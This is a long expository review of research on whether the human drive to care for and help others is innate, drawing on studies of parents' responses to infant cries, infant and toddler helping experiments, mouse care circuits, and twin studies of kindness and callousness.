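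The result is an odds ratio. Suppose a mother picks up her baby after 2 of 10 cries, so the odds are 2 to 8, or 0.25. In 21 other five-second periods she picks him up once, so the odds are 1 to 20, or 0.05. The odds ratio is 0.25/0.05 = 5, while a ratio of 1 would mean that crying made no difference. In every country, the average was at or above 1 for picking up the baby and for talking to him. It was below 1 for showing affection, distracting him, and "nurturing" (feeding, cleaning and changing nappies). Not every result was statistically significant in the countries with small samples.

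The agreement between countries is impressive, but it doesn't show that the response is innate. These mothers had been looking after their babies for over five months, and mothers everywhere can learn that picking up a baby tends to stop the crying. Being filmed may also have affected how they responded. Five seconds is little time to start feeding a baby, so the low figure for nurturing is probably weak evidence about whether mothers feed hungry infants.

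Bornstein and colleagues also scanned the brains of 43 American mothers. Areas involved in preparing movement and speech became more active when the mothers heard their own baby cry than when they heard matched noise. Scans of 44 mothers in Shanghai, who heard unfamiliar babies cry, gave similar results. The same movement area also responded when the Chinese mothers heard laughter, babbling and women crying. Infant cries produced their strongest response slightly further back, in a part more directly involved in carrying out movements, but the peak for babbling was only about 5 millimetres away. Such a small distance is weak evidence that crying makes mothers especially ready to act.

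In the study's third scan, of just 12 Italian women, mothers' brains responded differently from those of women without children. Bornstein and colleagues take this as a sign that motherhood changes the brain quickly. The sample is too small to settle whether the response is fixed from birth, but the result hardly supports that view. A press statement from the NIH (2017), the American health research agency whose scientists led the study, nevertheless called the mothers' responses "hard-wired".

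Better evidence for an unlearned component comes from adults without children. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* measured the magnetic fields produced by their brain activity, which gives much more precise timing than a scan. Their brains responded differently to infant and adult cries within 100 to 200 milliseconds, in areas involved in hearing, emotion and movement. This is probably too fast for deliberate thought, but learning could still explain it, since people also recognise a familiar voice quickly and most adults have heard many babies. Some of the early difference may also reflect the fact that infant cries sound different from adult ones.

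### What experience changes in people

In Lindová, Špinka and Nováková's *Decoding of Baby Calls* (2015), 333 adults heard recordings of 19 infants and distinguished unpleasant situations from pleasant ones almost perfectly. Recognising pain is harder, according to an experiment by Siloé Corvin, Nicolas Mathevon and colleagues described in Neuroscience News (2022). Parents of young babies could tell cries of pain from cries of mild discomfort, even with a baby they had never heard before, but adults with no experience of childcare typically could not.

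The news report concludes that the ability to interpret a baby's pain is learned. That is a reasonable reading, although parents of young babies may also differ from other adults in their hormones and amount of sleep. But knowing what a cry means is different from caring about it. Someone who cannot tell whether a baby is in pain or only cold may still badly want the crying to stop. The drive to respond could therefore be innate even if people learn how to respond from experience.

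At home, parents can use more than sound to interpret a cry, because they can see the baby and remember when he last ate. *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity* found that parents' explanations of a cry in this setting matched what eventually stopped it 75% of the time.

Caring for a child is also linked to lower testosterone in men. In *Longitudinal evidence that fatherhood decreases testosterone in human males* (2011), Lee Gettler and colleagues followed 624 young men in the Philippines for about four and a half years. Among those who found a partner and became fathers, testosterone fell by a median of 26% in the morning and 34% in the evening, much more than among men who stayed single and childless. Fathers who spent at least three hours a day on childcare had lower levels than fathers who did none. Because the researchers measured the same men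 before and after they became fathers, they could rule out that men with low testosterone were more likely to become fathers. The study could not show whether the fall made the men more responsive to their babies.

In *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences* (2014), Eyal Abraham and colleagues scanned new parents' brains while they watched videos of their own infants. The amygdala, an area important for emotion and vigilance, responded about as strongly in fathers who were their child's main carer as in mothers, and more strongly than in fathers who mainly helped a mother. The fathers who were main carers were gay men raising a child with a male partner, so the two groups of fathers differed in more than the time they spent on childcare. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a strong amygdala response requires pregnancy.

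Prolactin, a hormone best known for its role in milk production, is a plausible mechanism for such changes in male mice. It acts on the galanin neurons that Wu and colleagues identified. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* reports that prolactin excited 11 of the 13 such neurons tested in virgin males. Nobody has shown that the same happens in human fathers.

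### Why a brain response is not yet help

A person who helps a crying baby has to notice the cry, feel moved by it, approach, and then do something useful. Most of the human measurements concern the first two steps. Activity in a movement area of the brain does not show which movement the person is about to make, and an exasperated parent may be preparing to shout. Bornstein and colleagues acknowledge that crying sometimes provokes abuse, and that whether a mother's reaction helps or harms may depend on the mother. The male mice that climbed a barrier to attack pups are an extreme example of responding to an infant without helping it.

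A stronger response is also not always a better one. *A Prospective Longitudinal Study of Perceived Infant Outcomes at 18–24 Months* reports brain scans of mothers in the first month after birth. Mothers with more anxious, intrusive thoughts about their baby responded more strongly to the baby's cry in several areas that process sound and movement, but less strongly in part of the reward system. A researcher who looked only at the sound and movement areas might mistake a mother's worry for devotion.

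Depression can weaken a mother's caring response to her infant's cries. Esposito, Manian and colleagues (2017), in *Response to Infant Cry*, found that depressed mothers fed, rocked and touched their crying infants less than other mothers did, and responded only to shorter, higher-pitched cries. If these mothers had a drive to care for their infants, it did not reliably produce care by itself.

### Neglect and infanticide under hardship

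Jamieson and Kohl describe how hunger can make virgin female mice neglect or attack pups they would otherwise care for. Researchers can produce the same behaviour by activating the neurons that normally signal hunger, because those neurons inhibit cells in the part of the hypothalamus that promotes care. Hunger therefore acts directly on the care system, as well as giving the animal something else to do.

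Virgin females that have spent time with pups do not attack them when hungry. Injecting a stress hormone into the brains of virgin female rats suppressed care and, at high doses, led them to kill pups, but earlier experience with pups prevented the killing. Mothers are even harder to deter from caring for pups, and will run towards an exposed pup when a threat appears.

Human parents also abandon and kill infants, more often in some circumstances than in others. In *Homicide* (1988), the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson examined anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies. Most of the recorded reasons for infanticide were that the infant was deformed or very ill, that a man doubted he was the father, or that the mother could not cope, for instance because she had twins, an older child still at the breast, or no man to support her. In these situations, raising the infant would have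 been least likely to leave the parents with more surviving descendants.

That fits an evolved drive which weakens when care is unlikely to succeed. But anthropologists mostly recorded what people told them, and people tend to give reasons their neighbours accept. Where a norm requires parents to kill one of a pair of twins, a mother may obey it despite a very strong wish to keep both.

The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues in *Mother Nature* (1999) that a human mother's commitment to her newborn depends heavily on how much help she expects from others. Human children take so long to raise that mothers could seldom have done it alone. Hrdy also reports that reformers in nineteenth-century France made poor women stay with their newborns for eight days and breastfeed them. The share who abandoned their babies fell by more than half, although the women were as poor as before. Contact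 seems to have strengthened their attachment, much as it protected pups from hungry mice. But the women were also supervised, and some may have kept their babies because they felt pressure to.

Infanticide is therefore poor evidence that people lack an innate drive to care for infants, though it is good evidence that any such drive does not work in all circumstances. It is unclear whether hardship weakens the drive in humans, as hunger does in mice, or leaves it intact but overrides it. Some parents grieve for an infant they abandoned, which suggests that the drive sometimes remains intact.

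### From infants to adults and strangers

A drive to care for infants would explain much more about human kindness if it also applied to other people. Gęsiarz and Crockett's proposal that concern for strangers grew out of parental care depends on the drive extending this far. A surprisingly wide range of infant cries can trigger it. Bornstein and colleagues cite experiments in which mother deer approached loudspeakers playing the distress calls of infant seals, bats, cats and humans, as though to help a fawn.

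In other ways, the drive to care for infants is narrow. Kohl and colleagues found that galanin neurons in mice were very active around pups and hardly active around adults. Jamieson and Kohl report that the reward areas of human mothers often respond more strongly to their own infant than to an unfamiliar one. The same drive could make a mother devoted to her own baby and indifferent to other people's.

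In experiments, mice seem to show concern for unconscious adults. In *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, mice spent more time in the middle of an enclosure when an anaesthetised cagemate lay there, but not when a toy mouse did. Their attention helped the cagemate wake up. Arakawa (2025) discusses a similar study in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, in which mice investigated an unconscious companion's mouth and pulled its tongue out.

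This behaviour resembles first aid and benefits the other mouse, but the motive is much less certain, and Arakawa warns against reading human intentions into it. The comparison with a toy cannot separate concern from ordinary interest in another animal that is behaving strangely, because a toy doesn't smell like a mouse. Earlier research on mice that free trapped cagemates had the same difficulty. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* attributed the freeing to interest in the tube that held the cagemate, and the mice spent a good deal of time inside tubes they had just opened.

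The most direct evidence that parenting and helping adults are connected is anatomical. Jamieson and Kohl cite recent work in mice showing that some of the hypothalamic neurons involved in parenting are also involved in helping adults, which they see as support for the idea that helping evolved from parental care. The overlap is only partial, though, and the same part of the hypothalamus also contributes to mating, so the shared neurons may serve social contact in general. Nobody has been able to silence the response to infants in people to test whether their kindness to strangers also declines.

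## Experiments with infants and young children

Adults have lived among other people for decades, so their reactions to a crying baby can't show what people would do untaught. Researchers therefore test children as young as possible and consider how much those children could already have been taught. A three-day-old has been taught almost nothing, but an 18-month-old has spent months handing things to smiling parents, and a three-year-old hears instructions all day.

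### Newborns who cry when others cry

The psychologist Marvin Simner played recordings to three-day-old babies. They cried more at the cry of another newborn than at white noise, an artificial cry or the cry of an older infant. *Contagious Crying Revisited* (Vreden, Renner and colleagues, 2025) reports that several teams have replicated the result. Newborns also cry less at recordings of their own cries. Jensen and colleagues take these findings as a sign that people are "deeply connected to others' internal states" from the start of life.

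*Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* describes a different explanation from psychoanalysts, who held that babies cannot yet tell their own distress from anyone else's. Babies' weaker reaction to their own cries counts against this, because a baby who confused the two should react to both alike. But the difference isn't evidence of concern either, because babies have heard their own cries before and may react more to another baby's cry because it is newer.

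A cry is also an unpleasant noise, and white noise is a poor comparison because it lacks the features that make crying so hard to listen to. *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* compared two-year-olds' reactions to crying and to white noise altered to resemble it more closely. The toddlers had slightly negative reactions of about equal strength to both sounds.

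Vreden and colleagues used a better-matched comparison sound with 313 infants aged 10 to 11 months in a Ugandan city, the Ugandan countryside and north-east England. Each infant heard a minute of crying, laughing, babbling and an artificial siren that rose and fell in loudness as crying does. The researchers covered the mothers' ears so that the infants could not pick up their mothers' reactions. They filmed the infants with a thermal camera because emotional arousal changes blood flow in the nose. Nose temperature changed more during crying than during the siren or babbling. It also changed more during laughter than during the siren, so the change probably reflects excitement at a human voice as much as distress. The infants' visible behaviour is better evidence, since they reacted more strongly to crying than to the siren or laughter.

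By ten months, though, infants have had plenty of chances to learn what crying means. Learning is less likely to explain the newborn results, but those studies were less well controlled. Together, the two sets of results make an unlearned sensitivity to other babies' cries fairly likely. This sensitivity does not necessarily lead to help. *The typical and atypical development of empathy* describes observations in which children under three were mostly indifferent when a classmate cried. A newborn's crying could even be self-interested, if a baby who stays quiet while another cries has to wait longer for milk.

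### Do infants prefer helpers?

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden "Climber" with large eyes that tried to get up a hill and slid back. One character then pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down from above. Given a choice between the two, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. They also preferred a neutral character to the hinderer. Nobody teaches six-month-olds to judge strangers, so many psychologists read the result as evidence that some moral evaluation is innate.

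*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offered a simpler explanation. The Climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, and infants may have liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* with experiments that compared the effect of the bouncing with that of a social cue, the Climber's gaze, and concluded that infants' choices depended on whether the Climber looked towards the top, as though it wanted to get there.

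Other laboratories had trouble finding the preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice repeated a puppet show about opening a box. In the original study, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper, but neither attempt reproduced this result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, ran the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

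In the largest test, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), 37 laboratories on five continents used one procedure, registered in advance. They tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, and could include 567 in the analysis. Among infants who saw one character help the Climber and another hinder it, 49.34% chose the helper. Other infants saw the same characters push a lifeless object up or down, and 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

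If about half of the 567 infants saw the social version, the margin of error is around six percentage points either way. That rules out a preference close to the original result among infants of this age who watch this scene and then reach. There could still be a true preference of 54% or 55%, but a study of a few dozen infants would be far too small to detect it, so the early successes would be hard to explain except by luck or some feature of the original procedure.

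The result doesn't show that infants cannot tell helping from hindering, since they might notice the difference without it affecting which character they reach for. It also doesn't cover other scenes or older children. The infants only watched, so the result is not evidence against an innate drive to help. A strong preference for helpers would not have been evidence for one either, because infants could favour helpers for being useful to be near. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* also raises the possibility that infants take helping as a sign of who is close to whom, rather than of who is good.

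Hamlin and her colleagues have since reported positive results by measuring how long infants look instead. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, showed five-day-old babies two films side by side of a grey ball that kept rolling back down a slope. Another ball pushed it to the top in one film and to the bottom in the other. The babies looked at the helping for an average of 46 seconds and at the hindering for 30, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at the helping. When the grey ball never moved by itself, only 6 of 18 other babies looked longer at the upward push. In a repeat of the main experiment with 18 new babies, 14 again looked longer at the helping, though the team could not repeat the control condition because the lead researcher changed universities.

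Five-day-old babies can have learned almost nothing about help, so this would be strong evidence if it held up in larger samples. But they may have looked longer at the helping film because newborns prefer to watch things that move together, not because they approve of helping. Both balls head uphill in that film, whereas they move against each other in the hindering film. The control can't exclude this explanation, because its first ball didn't seem to be trying to go anywhere.

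Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used video calls to show infants a puppet show in which one character returned a lost ball and another took it away. The infants looked longer at the helper when both characters always behaved the same way, but a single inconsistent act at the beginning removed the effect. They argue that the preference for helpers is robust when all published studies, including failures, are pooled. But pooling can't correct for small failed studies that nobody published, whereas the 37 laboratories had committed to reporting whatever they found, so their result on reaching deserves more weight. The looking results need a test of the same size. Hamlin has had difficulty repeating classic findings in the laboratory, though not online, according to the notes to *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate.

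### Toddlers who help

Children begin to help soon after their first birthday. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello gave 24 toddlers aged 18 months ten chances to help an unfamiliar man. For example, he dropped a clothes peg while hanging up a towel, or walked into the doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines. Twenty-two of the toddlers helped at least once, usually within ten seconds and before he had looked at them or mentioned the problem. He did not thank or reward them. They seldom fetched the peg when he threw it down on purpose, so they were not just returning dropped objects. Three young chimpanzees raised by people also fetched things that were out of reach. This suggests that such simple help does not require a full human upbringing, although these chimpanzees had received much of one.

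Children failed to help more often than the headline figure suggests. Hammond and Brownell (2018) point out in *Happily Unhelpful* that in more than half of the tasks, fewer than half of the toddlers helped. They also cite an experiment in which no infant helped a woman who seemed to have hurt her knee. *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood* (Paz, Davidov and colleagues, 2023) followed 151 Israeli children and found that, at 18 months, about half brought an experimenter the pen she had dropped. Toddlers comfort and share with strangers much less often than they fetch things for them.

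Hammond and Brownell argue that such unreliable behaviour is hard to reconcile with the view that evolution built a helping mechanism into infants. But an innate drive can depend on circumstances. A toddler in an unfamiliar room may be too wary to help, or may not understand what the adult needs. Toddlers help more when the adult gives more hints, and younger ones need more hints than older ones.

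Toddlers' motives for helping are less clear. Hammond and Brownell asked 528 American parents of children aged one to four about chores at home, and about three quarters said that their child's help was sometimes unhelpful. Parents most often thought that their children helped for praise, then for fun and to spend time with them. They mentioned concern for other people less often, and parents of one-year-olds mentioned it less than parents of older children. Parents can only guess at motives, but a child who enjoys joining in would pick up a peg even without wishing to benefit anyone.

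### What encouragement adds

By 18 months, many children have had a lot of practice at helping. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* (Kärtner and Köster, 2024) reviews several studies in which toddlers helped more if their caregivers had encouraged and praised helping early in the second year. Some of these studies followed the children over time, which makes it less likely that caregivers were merely responding to children who already helped.

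Gross, Drummond and colleagues' *Individual differences in toddlers' social understanding and prosocial behavior* (2015) shows the danger of reading too much into such correlations. Among 325 children aged 18 to 30 months, those whose parents did more to encourage prosocial behaviour helped more at home and fetched more objects in the laboratory, but shared less. Parents probably try harder when a child won't share, which is a more likely explanation than encouragement making children selfish. The opposite could happen with helping, if parents find it more rewarding to encourage a willing child.

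In an experiment by Audun Dahl and colleagues, described by Kärtner and Köster, experimenters encouraged and praised some toddlers and not others. The encouragement increased helping at 13 to 15 months but not in older toddlers. So adults can make children start helping earlier, and Warneken and Tomasello's 18-month-olds may have helped readily partly because they had been encouraged at home. The experiment doesn't establish whether encouragement creates a wish to help or only shows children who already have the wish what to do. It also doesn't establish that children would never help without encouragement.

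### Rewards and signs of concern

*Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) found that toddlers who had been given rewards for helping later helped less than those who had not. If they helped only for what they got out of it, rewards should have made them help more. When children helped, an adult gave some of them a cube that worked an attractive toy, praised others, and did nothing for the rest. Once there were no more cubes, the children who had received them helped about half the time. Those who had received nothing helped almost nine times in ten, and those who had been praised helped nearly as often.

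The children may have been disappointed at not getting the cube they had come to expect, but that would not explain the drop in helping under the simple learning rule described earlier. Under that rule, an action that loses its reward should not end up worth less than if it had never been rewarded. Something else must have happened. Perhaps the children were annoyed, or perhaps they had begun to see helping as a way of getting cubes. Economists find a similar crowding out in adults. Each group had only about a dozen children, but Julia Ulber and colleagues later found the same pattern for sharing in 96 three-year-olds (*Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, 2016). Material rewards reduced later sharing, but praise did not.

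The children may still have wanted credit for helping. *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, by Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello (2012), describes an experiment designed to distinguish this motive from concern for the person being helped. Pupils widen with arousal, so the team measured the pupils of two-year-olds who had watched an adult struggle to reach something. Some children could then help, some saw another adult help, and some saw nobody help. Their pupils stayed wide if nobody helped, but narrowed equally whether the child or the other adult helped. A child who wanted thanks or a good reputation should have remained aroused after someone else helped.

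A dislike of unfinished tasks or misplaced objects is not enough to explain why the children helped. In a follow-up, *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (2016), Hepach and colleagues let two-year-olds choose between returning an object that the adult needed and one he did not, although returning either would have restored order. The children chose the one he needed, and those with wider pupils helped faster.

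These studies are the best evidence that immediate rewards and approval don't fully explain why toddlers help. But they can't show whether toddlers' concern for others is innate or acquired during two years of family life.

Children's willingness to help depends on what they have to give up. Margarita Svetlova and colleagues found that toddlers of 18 and 30 months were less willing to warm a shivering adult with their own blanket than with the adult's. But *Direct cost does not impact on young children’s spontaneous helping behavior* (Nielsen, Gigante and Collier-Baker, 2014) describes an experiment in which 45 four-year-olds watched a woman fail to get jellybeans out of a box. Thirty-seven helped her all three times, including 12 of the 15 who knew that they could have the sweets themselves if she failed. The children had just learned how to open the box and may have enjoyed doing it, and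 giving up sweets they had never held was probably easier than giving up their own blanket would have been.

### Keeping rules when the parent leaves

The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska distinguished two ways in which two- and three-year-olds may obey their parents. In committed compliance, the child treats the parent's request as though it were her own idea and carries on without reminders. In situational compliance, she cooperates only while the parent keeps prompting, and her attention soon wanders. Children may finish a task, such as putting away toys, with either kind of compliance.

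*The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001) followed just over 100 children from 14 to 45 months of age. The researchers filmed each child with her mother in two situations. In one, the mother asked the child to put away many toys, and in the other, she told the child not to touch some especially attractive toys on a shelf. The mother then left the room, and the researchers recorded whether the child went on tidying or left the forbidden toys untouched.

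Children who had shown more committed compliance kept their mother's rules better in her absence, but situational compliance did not predict this. Committed compliance therefore reflects something close to an internalised norm. The test is imperfect, however, because a three-year-old knows that her mother will return and may then notice a toy out of place.

The study also found that early internalisation was uneven. Children found it much harder to keep up a dull activity than to leave something alone, and a child who was good at one was not necessarily good at the other. Fearful children were better at obeying prohibitions. Kochanska's earlier *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children with Different Temperaments* (1997) found that gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience in fearful children, while a secure and responsive relationship with the mother mattered more for fearless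 ones. If temperament is partly inborn, the same upbringing will instil norms more easily in some children than in others. However, these are correlations within families, and the genes that parents and children share may partly explain them.

### Three-year-olds who correct others

Children of this age also object when others break rules. In *The Sources of Normativity* (2008), Hannes Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds a made-up game. A puppet then joined in and broke the rules. Many three-year-olds objected that this was not how the game went, or showed the puppet the right way. Two-year-olds also reacted, but less explicitly. Children protested less when the puppet did the same thing outside the game.

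The action was the same in both cases, so the difference can't be explained alone by Heyes's suggestion that children object to such puppets because their actions are unfamiliar. Heyes could still answer that the children had learned to expect one action whenever someone announced the game, and were reacting to the surprise.

Three-year-olds infer rules with very little teaching. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Marco Schmidt and colleagues (2016) had an adult do something with an object once, without saying how it ought to be done. Children still corrected a puppet that did it differently, even though no such rule existed. This eagerness to find norms could be innate, as Jensen and colleagues suspect, but three years of hearing "not like that" would also teach a child that there is a right way to do most things.

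Correcting a puppet also requires no sacrifice and may please the adults in the room, so it is weak evidence that children have internalised the rule.

### When children pay to be fair

Children can know that they should share equally for years before they do it. In *I Should but I Won't* (2013), Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris gave children aged three to eight some stickers to divide with another child. Children of every age said that they and others should share equally, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds did. When the researchers asked other children to predict what they would do, those under seven correctly said that they would keep more for themselves, so the younger children were not overcome by temptation at the last moment. In the earlier formula for a person's choice, the standard y is in place by the age of three, but its weight A is still small.

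Ernst Fehr, Helen Bernhard and Bettina Rockenbach found a similar change in *Egalitarianism in Young Children* (2008). Children could either keep two sweets or share them equally with another child. Fewer than one in ten of the three- and four-year-olds chose to share, against 45% of the seven- and eight-year-olds. Four-year-olds who will give up their own jellybeans to open a box for a stranger may still refuse to divide sweets evenly. Helping and fairness seem to develop separately, and fairness comes later and after far more teaching.

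Around the same age, children also become skilled at managing what others think of them. *Children Develop a Veil of Fairness* (Shaw et al., 2014) found that six- to eight-year-olds divided prizes less fairly when the experimenter would not find out. So some of the fairness that appears at seven depends on whether others will know. Societies also differ in how common costly sharing becomes among children, and at what age.

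## Twin studies, brain injury and severe neglect

When a stranger drops a peg, some 18-month-olds hand it back within seconds, while others only watch him struggle. Experiments with children mostly report averages, so they can't explain such differences. Researchers look for the causes by comparing twins and by studying people who show unusually little concern for others, including some who had a brain injury or severe neglect in early childhood.

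### How twin studies work

Identical twins have the same genes, whereas fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in kindness than fraternal twins, genes are a likely reason.

Researchers divide the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. A, the heritability, is the share associated with genetic differences. C is the share associated with the "shared environment", the environmental influences that make children in one family alike, such as their parents' income or style of discipline. E is the rest, which includes measurement error and experiences that only one twin has, such as an illness or a chance friendship.

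Identical twins share their genes and their home, so their correlation should be A + C. For fraternal twins it should be ½A + C. Suppose teachers rate the kindness of many pairs, and the ratings correlate at 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins. The difference of 0.2 is half of A, so A is 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for C and 0.4 for E.

The calculation assumes that other people don't make identical twins more alike by treating them more alike. Felson (2014) notes that identical twins have more similar environments, but there is little evidence that this affects how similarly they turn out. Even a small effect would matter, because the calculation doubles it. If similar treatment had raised the identical twins' correlation from 0.55 to 0.6, the true heritability would be 30% rather than 40%.

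### Why some children are kinder than others

In the largest study of young children, Knafo and Plomin's *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood* (2006), parents of 9,424 pairs of twins rated their children's prosocial behaviour at ages two, three, four and seven. Genes accounted for 32% of the differences at two and 61% at seven, while the share for the family environment fell from 47% to 3%. Teachers' ratings at seven gave similar results. *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, a paper on South Korean twins, cites a similar trend in 619 older pairs, with genes accounting for 46% of the differences between children aged 5 to 10 and 87% between those aged 11 to 16.

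C reflects only the differences between families, so a low C by age seven doesn't show that parents hardly matter. If every family teaches its children to share toys and say sorry, that teaching adds nothing to C, however much it changes the children. Parents can also affect two siblings differently, which counts towards E. If gentle discipline works best on fearful children, as Kochanska's research suggests, the standard calculation can count part of the discipline's effect as genetic.

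Genes can also act through other people. A naturally cheerful girl may get more smiles when she shares, and so learn to share more. The smiles are part of her environment, but her genes helped cause them, so twin studies count their effect as genetic. Older children have more say in how they spend their time and with whom, which may be one reason heritability rises with age.

Adopted children offer a partial check, because they don't inherit their genes from the parents who bring them up. *Examination of promotive and protective effects on early adolescent prosocial behavior* followed both adopted children and children living with their biological parents, and found that parental warmth at age 7 predicted more prosocial behaviour at age 11. However, kind children may make it easier for their parents to be warm.

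The estimates also depend on how researchers measure kindness. *Parental and Genetic Contributions to Prosocial Behavior During Childhood* (2014) found higher heritability in parents' questionnaires than in observed behaviour. According to *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, parents' ratings of seven-year-olds give heritability estimates of 60–69%, but an experiment with children aged seven to nine found no significant influence of either genes or the shared environment. Parents can draw on months of behaviour, whereas an experiment captures a few minutes in which a child may be tired or shy. Parents may also exaggerate how alike their identical twins are.

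The trend with age also appears when researchers observe children's behaviour instead of relying on questionnaires. In *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy*, mothers and experimenters pretended to hurt themselves in front of 409 pairs of twins between 14 and 36 months old. As the children got older, genetic influence on their reactions grew and the influence of the shared environment shrank. Children who showed more empathy also tended to help more, but that connection was mainly environmental. Genes may therefore affect how strongly a toddler reacts to someone's pain more than whether she tries to help.

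The same genes don't seem to influence every kind of prosocial behaviour. In *Genetic and environmental contributions to children's prosocial behavior*, Knafo-Noam, Vertsberger and Israel (2018) reanalysed earlier data on children aged three and a half. They found overlapping genetic influences on sharing and comforting, but the link between helping and comforting came from the environment.

### Giving and trust in games

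Heritability is generally lower when adults play for money. *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues, 2009) estimated that genes explain about 20% of the differences in how much people give and in how willing they are to take risks. A single decision is a noisy measure of even a fairly stable tendency to cooperate. This noise counts towards E, so 20% may underestimate the heritability of the tendency itself.

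Heritability also varies with other players' behaviour, even when the same people play the same game. *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* (Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues, 2015) asked twins how much they would pay into a common pot, both without knowing what the others had paid and for different amounts that the others might have paid. Heritability was small overall, but larger when the others had paid a lot. Perhaps nearly everyone holds back when others give little, and people differ more when others are generous.

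Studies disagree about how heritable trust is. *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* (Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma, 2014) found almost no genetic influence among 1,012 participants. *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents* (Wootton, Davis and colleagues, 2016) put the heritability of general trust at 57% in more than 7,000 British twins. A second estimate in the same paper, based on measured differences in DNA, was much lower, though even this sample was small for that method.

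Part of the trouble may be that "trust" refers to several things. In *Trust is heritable, whereas distrust is not*, some female twins chose how much of their own money to send to another player, and others chose how much of the other player's money to take. Genes explained some of the differences in sending but none in taking, while shared upbringing explained some of the differences in taking but none in sending. *Childhood environmental adversity is not linked to lower levels of cooperative behaviour* found no correlation between how trusting people said they were and how much they sent in a trust game.

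### Why heritability can't measure innateness

Heritability concerns differences between people, so these figures don't measure how much of any one child's kindness is innate. They can rise when people's surroundings change but their genes do not.

Suppose genetic differences in some town contribute 4 units to the variation in kindness, and differences in upbringing, friends and luck contribute 6. Heritability is 4/10, or 40%. The town then provides much better care for its worst-treated children, and the contribution from upbringing, friends and luck falls from 6 to 2. Heritability rises to 4/6, or 67%, although nobody's genes have changed and the children have become kinder because of their surroundings.

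An innate drive that was equally strong in everyone would have a heritability of zero, as having two legs would, so low heritability wouldn't rule out an innate drive. High heritability wouldn't establish one either, because genes may influence how easily a child learns norms. Twin studies are good evidence that children who are taught much the same things won't all become equally kind. Researchers have to study more unusual people to learn whether concern for others can be missing altogether.

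### Callous children and psychopathy

Psychologists use the term "callous-unemotional traits" for a marked lack of guilt, empathy and concern in a child. Children who have these traits and also behave very badly have a higher risk of psychopathy as adults. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include lacking empathy and guilt, manipulating others and, often, planned violence. In *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, Viding and McCrory (2017) refuse to call any child a psychopath, because the traits can change as the child grows up.

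An earlier study by Viding's group, *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of twins. The researchers identified the most callous children and checked how callous their twins were. If genes matter, the identical twin of a very callous child should also score high, and a fraternal twin should be closer to the average. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* gives the resulting heritability as 67%. Genes also had a very strong influence on antisocial behaviour in the callous children, and the shared environment had none. In antisocial children who were not callous, genes and the shared environment each had a moderate influence on the behaviour.

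According to Viding and McCrory, most other estimates for callous-unemotional traits fall between 45% and 72%, though the estimate from one study of five-year-olds was only 25%. The 2005 study used the same group of British twins as Knafo and Plomin and Wootton and colleagues did, so anything unusual about that group would affect the results for kindness, trust and callousness alike.

Viding and McCrory write that badly behaved children with these traits are less likely to notice, recognise or react to fear and sadness in other people. In several studies, their amygdala responded less to frightened faces than that of other children, including children who behaved badly but were not callous. Brain areas that usually respond to another person's pain were also less active. Yet these children had no difficulty understanding what other people intended.

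Jensen and colleagues draw this distinction between knowing what someone feels and caring about it. It explains why some AI alignment researchers cite psychopathy as evidence that kindness requires an innate drive. The third layer seems to remain partly intact, since adults with psychopathy can be loyal when it serves their interests.

Psychopathy involves more than a weak response to distress, however. Callous children often seem unmoved by punishment, and they adapt poorly when the actions that bring rewards and punishments change. In one experiment, an unexpected punishment reduced activity in part of the prefrontal cortex in most children but not in callous ones. A child who learns little from disapproval may fail to internalise norms even if his response to distress is normal. Later work found the same learning problems in badly behaved children who were not callous, so the weak response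 to distress is probably more distinctive of callous children. But that weak response may itself result partly from how the child grew up.

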